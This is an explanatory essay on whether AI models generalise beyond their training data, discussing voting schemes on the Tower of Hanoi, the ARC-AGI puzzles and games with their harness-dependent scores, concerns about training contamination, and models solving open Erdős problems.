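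If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the votes are independent and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of completing $s$ moves with a required lead of $k$ votes is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With 20 disks and 99.9% accuracy per vote, taking one vote per move gives practically no chance of success. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

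The network was only one part of the system that solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and the outside program tracked the position, removed doubtful answers and counted the votes. The network therefore didn't have to find a procedure or carry one through a long solution. It only had to apply a stated rule to one new position at a time. It did that well, and its error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. With 20 disks there are about 3.5 billion legal positions, far more than anyone is likely to have written out in training text. Voting can't create the ability to apply the rule to new positions, because it only selects the most common answer. So the network generalised the single step to every puzzle size tested.

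The models that Hu and colleagues taught to follow a program for column addition also combined a general rule with unreliable execution.

### Mistakes that voting can't fix

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a certain move right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of choosing the right move to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues saw little sign of such repeated mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got none of them wrong both times, although one move in the full solution took 18 rounds of voting.

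In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found many more such mistakes in Checker Jumping. They tested newer models than Apple had, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, and put the best strategy in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15. Taking more votes didn't help, because the model kept choosing the same wrong move.

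The models could sometimes get these moves right if they predicted several moves at once. Pushkin and Abbé had them predict eight moves at a time whenever the models' first answers disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. When it predicted only one move per call, it failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour.

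The models seem to have a procedure that works for most positions but fails at a few. Their mistakes recur at the same positions, which random slips can't explain. Ignorance of the strategy can't explain them either, because the prompt included it. Different models struggled at largely different positions, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Gaps in each model's training data could produce this pattern, as the coverage view would predict, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

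## Tasks made new for the test

Some tests use tasks that did not exist when developers trained the model, so, as with the new axioms that Li recommends, the model has no familiar original to recognise. A new task may still resemble tasks in the training data, and most of the arguments about these tests concern how close the resemblance is.

### Learning a rule from three examples

The best-known tests of this kind follow François Chollet's definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of how well it performs a given task, because practice alone can produce high skill. Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and come to play chess equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. A language model's score on school mathematics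 doesn't measure intelligence in this sense, because nobody outside the company that trained it knows how much practice it had.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver gets two attempts to find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every puzzle has its own rule and assumes only what children usually know before the age of four, such as that objects hold together and can be counted.

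Here is a small puzzle in the same style, where R is a red square, B a blue one and a dot an empty one:

| Row | Example 1, before | After | Example 2, before | After | Example 3, before | After | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | R · · | · · · | · B · | · B · | · R · | · · · | R · B |
| Middle | · · · | · · · | · · · | · · · | · · · | · R · | · · R |
| Bottom | · · B | R · B | R · · | R · · | · B · | · B · | B · · |

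Only red squares fall. The first example would also fit a rule that everything falls to the bottom, but in the second a blue square stays at the top with nothing beneath it. In the third, a red square stops when it lands on a blue one. In the test grid, the red square on the left therefore falls one row, and the red square on the right falls to the bottom. From top to bottom, the rows of the answer are · · B, R · · and B · R.

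A model can't have memorised this answer, but it has certainly read about things that fall until something stops them. ARC-AGI's designers accept this because they want every solver to know the basic ideas already and to find a new combination of them from very little evidence.

### Five years of low scores, then a rapid rise

Language models did poorly on the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, for about five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20% of a hidden set with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which trains a network further on each puzzle's examples before it answers. In March 2026, ordinary language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, but reasoning models had made rapid progress since late 2024.

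The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People take about 300 seconds on average per puzzle, compared with 30 for the originals, and at least two untrained people solved each one. The winner of the 2025 competition got 24% of the hidden puzzles right. Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% late that year, and 54% with an added program that made it check and revise its answers. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a verified score of 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 90%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

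### Could training have covered the puzzles?

The ARC Prize Foundation itself doubts that these scores reflect only an ability to handle new tasks. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the successful working. If this is repeated millions of times, the training data could fill with puzzles so similar to the hidden ones that the hidden ones are barely new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not.

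Its evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or specify which number stood for which colour. Yet the model's working used green for 3 and magenta for 6, which matches ARC's colour code. Gemini had clearly been trained on ARC material, which is not surprising because some of the puzzles are public. The match doesn't show that it was also trained on millions of imitation puzzles, or how much they would have helped.

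The winning team of 2025 relied heavily on artificial puzzles, along with test-time training. Its 4-billion-weight network still failed three quarters of the hidden set, so artificial puzzles don't guarantee a high score.

A neural network can also solve some puzzles without training on any others. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights that starts from random values and trains only on the grids of the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built some knowledge of grids into its structure, but it found the rules of the puzzles it solved from their examples alone. This result doesn't explain how large language models reach 90%.

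### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including undo and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

To keep the games different from one another, the designers compared the programs needed to solve them. If a single program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

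The score depends on how many actions the player takes. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, a player who completes a level in $a$ actions, where the human baseline is $h$, scores

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

for that level. A model that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. This follows Chollet's definition, since trying everything at random costs many actions, but it also means that a score of 30% doesn't imply that the model completed 30% of the levels.

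When ARC Prize states that people can solve all of the games, it means only that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. Alberto gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three months later. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra in September. On the same day, ARC Prize published a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness.

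### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it turns each screen into text, sends it to the model and carries out the action the model chooses. It also controls what the model can see of its earlier moves and reasoning.

OpenAI investigated the harness after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The model reasons privately before each move, and ARC Prize's standard harness discarded this reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI made a version that kept the reasoning and replaced old parts of the record with a summary (compaction). With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

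ARC Prize later adopted a similar arrangement, the Provider Adapter, as a second official harness. It tested Astra with both, at every setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

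Saved reasoning can't be the whole explanation. The Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 percentage points even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little or no private reasoning to save. Much of that gain probably came from the way the adapter keeps the record of the game. In the standard harness, Astra did better with effort set to none than with a little reasoning, perhaps because at the none setting it wrote its reasoning in the notes that the harness kept.

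The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with models tested in the same way. On the standard harness, the score rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison of Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

The 99.9% is at least as relevant to generalisation. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use and rejects harnesses built for the test. An early result showed the danger of purpose-built harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had designed its harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, where the human-devised strategy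 in the harness didn't transfer.

Astra also learned efficiently. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. At the launch, it was the number used by the second-best of ten first-time players, which is harder to match, so comparisons with the earliest scores are only approximate.

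Astra's notes recorded each game's rules and plans in a compact code of its own, such as "retract10 to2" for moving one mechanism. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 correctly noticed that one game involved mirror images, but then considered whether it was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 seems to have been looking for the nearest familiar case. Astra's notes look more like a description of the game it was playing, although what a model writes doesn't always show how it chooses its moves.

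### What a hidden test set rules out

According to *Schema* (2026), ARC Prize has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for tests that the organisers run, and 55 private games for competitions. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the semi-private games.

If the hidden games stay secret, no developer can train a model on them, so the model can't be recalling their solutions. Lukas Donkers of ARC Prize says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that laboratories could train on the games if they leaked. The semi-private set is less secure than the private one, because the organisers have to send it to the companies whose models they test.

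Keeping the test games secret does not stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. The developer can study the public games, make thousands more in the same style and reward the model for exploring them well. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference could reflect such practice, but the hidden games may also be harder.

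A test from another designer can provide better evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of a particular type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

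Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single unusual game might be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by less. The two positions are similar. Opus 5 probably became better at unfamiliar games in general and better still at games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which is what one would expect if its developer had trained it on similar games.

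### Keeping the game itself secret

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, hides even the type of task in *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026). The test consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must choose the best move in each. A program generated the positions by playing random games up to the middle and keeping positions with one best move. Epoch does not name the game or publish the prompt, any positions or the models' answers, so developers can't easily prepare for the test.

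Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) used a chess program to generate 100 new positions. When the test came out in December 2025, no model had reached 40%. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two got 75% right. A model can't recall a particular move for a new position, but its training data contain an enormous amount about chess, and anyone can use the published generator to make more practice puzzles.

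Hiding the game removes that second opportunity, at least until someone guesses what the game is. But the models have presumably been trained on a lot of text about the well-known original, so the game isn't new to them. Hiding it also prevents outsiders from judging how much the variant differs from the original and from checking the positions for mistakes. Critics found faulty questions in several of the obfuscated tests, and they could do so only because the questions were public.

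All these tests measure performance after a short time with a task, but learning a skill can take much longer. Epoch AI studied this slower learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game that people may need dozens of attempts to master. It gave models the rulebook, had them play 10 or 30 times, and told them to aim for a high score in the last fifth of their attempts. The models didn't improve with repeated play. Under Chollet's definition, that counts against them more than a low starting score would.

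### Controlled tests of learning from a prompt

When a model solves an ARC puzzle, it picks up a rule from examples in its prompt, usually without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is hard to tell whether the model learns something new from the examples or uses them to recognise a task it already knows. Either could explain why GPT-4 improved at base-9 addition after 16 examples.

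de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, and then asks how well it works. His experiments varied the examples, the models and the style and wording of the prompts, while accounting for memorisation and for differences between the examples and the test cases. As the number of examples grew, accuracy depended less and less on which examples, model or prompt he used. But models seemed to pick up regularities in the prompt itself, which made them sensitive to changes in the distribution of cases, especially when they used chain of thought. Their accuracy also varied between tasks that were formally similar.

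De Wynter concludes that models have only a limited ability to learn unseen tasks in this way. The variation in results between similar tasks is good evidence for that, because a learner that had found the underlying rule should manage both. His paper first appeared in September 2025, before the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) compared how models did on familiar and new problems about finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, then accepts or rejects the string. For example, a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's with an odd number of a's needs two states, odd and even, and switches between them at every a. The models had to design a machine to match a description, and a program can check whether the machine accepts exactly the right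 strings.

The team collected 90 problems whose solutions are on the web and made 180 new ones. People wrote 60 of the new problems by combining several conditions. The team made the other 120 by converting random machines into formulas that describe the strings the machines accept.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about definitions and facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
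| Published design problems | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |

On the new problems, the models scored between 20.67% and 59.12% without special prompting. Other prompting methods didn't remove the errors. Hints that gradually revealed the mistakes helped with shallow errors but didn't reliably help when a machine's whole structure was wrong. Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on the published problems mostly reflects memorisation.

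But the new problems are also harder. The team rates 74 of the 180 as hard and only 41 as easy. Its main example also compares problems of unequal difficulty. All three models designed a correct machine for strings whose third-to-last letter is a, but all three failed when the fourth-to-last letter had to be a and bb could not come before any a. The smallest correct machine has 8 states for the first problem and 17 for the second, though the team presents them as closely related. Memorisation may well explain part of the drop, but measuring that part would require comparing new and published problems that need machines of similar size.

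### Questions that nobody had answered

Open problems in mathematics give a stronger guarantee that a model has not memorised the solution, because no one has published one. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. Each solution had to be worth a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it.

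Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so a program could check the result. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

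A lead of two problems could easily be luck, but Epoch also let Astra make more attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved one of the two conjectures in all six of its attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three more at least once, for a total of five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

The failures are weak evidence about generalisation, because mathematicians had not solved these problems either, and nobody concludes that they lack general methods. Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder still. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

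The problems will not stay new. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. OpenAI published many of these solutions in a single release. All the models Epoch had tested by then were trained on data that ended before any of the solutions appeared. For later models, Epoch can leave out the problems whose solutions might be in their training data.

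### Does recombining known methods count?

A model that solves an open problem cannot have memorised the solution, but it may have used memorised techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of cases, from reproducing a published proof to combining known results in ways that can amount to real research. They warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and that experts may take a long time to judge how new a solution is. Bloom has also pointed out that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple variations on well-known techniques.

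One of Astra's two solutions shows how difficult the judgement is. The problem asks how many colours the points of a graph need if no line may join two points of the same colour. Suppose that any group of $n$ points needs only two colours after a few lines are deleted, and that the number of deletions allowed grows very slowly with $n$. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the growth is slow enough.

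The proof uses elementary methods. Roughly, it removes a few lines at a time until two colours are enough, then restores them in stages while controlling where the third colour appears. A specialist would know each step. But the conclusion contradicts what the three mathematicians expected, so Astra can't have reached it by repeating the prevailing opinion. On a first examination, Bloom and Adamczewski also found three distinct arguments among its six successful attempts, which would be odd if the model were retrieving one stored proof.

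Whether the proof counts as generalising depends on what has to be new. If the method must be new, the proof may not qualify, and neither would much of the mathematics that people publish. If a model only has to solve cases unlike those it learned from, combining familiar steps to settle an open question clearly qualifies. Zhao and colleagues' small networks failed at a far simpler task of this kind, which was to apply two familiar operations in a new combination.

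The coverage view no longer predicts much about what a model will be unable to do if it treats Astra's new proof as close to some of the many proofs about graphs in the training data. Coverage then has to include problems that specialists had failed to solve with the same literature. Quanta Magazine reports a case that is even harder for this view to explain, in which an AI solved an Erdős problem using a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had helped to solve other important problems.
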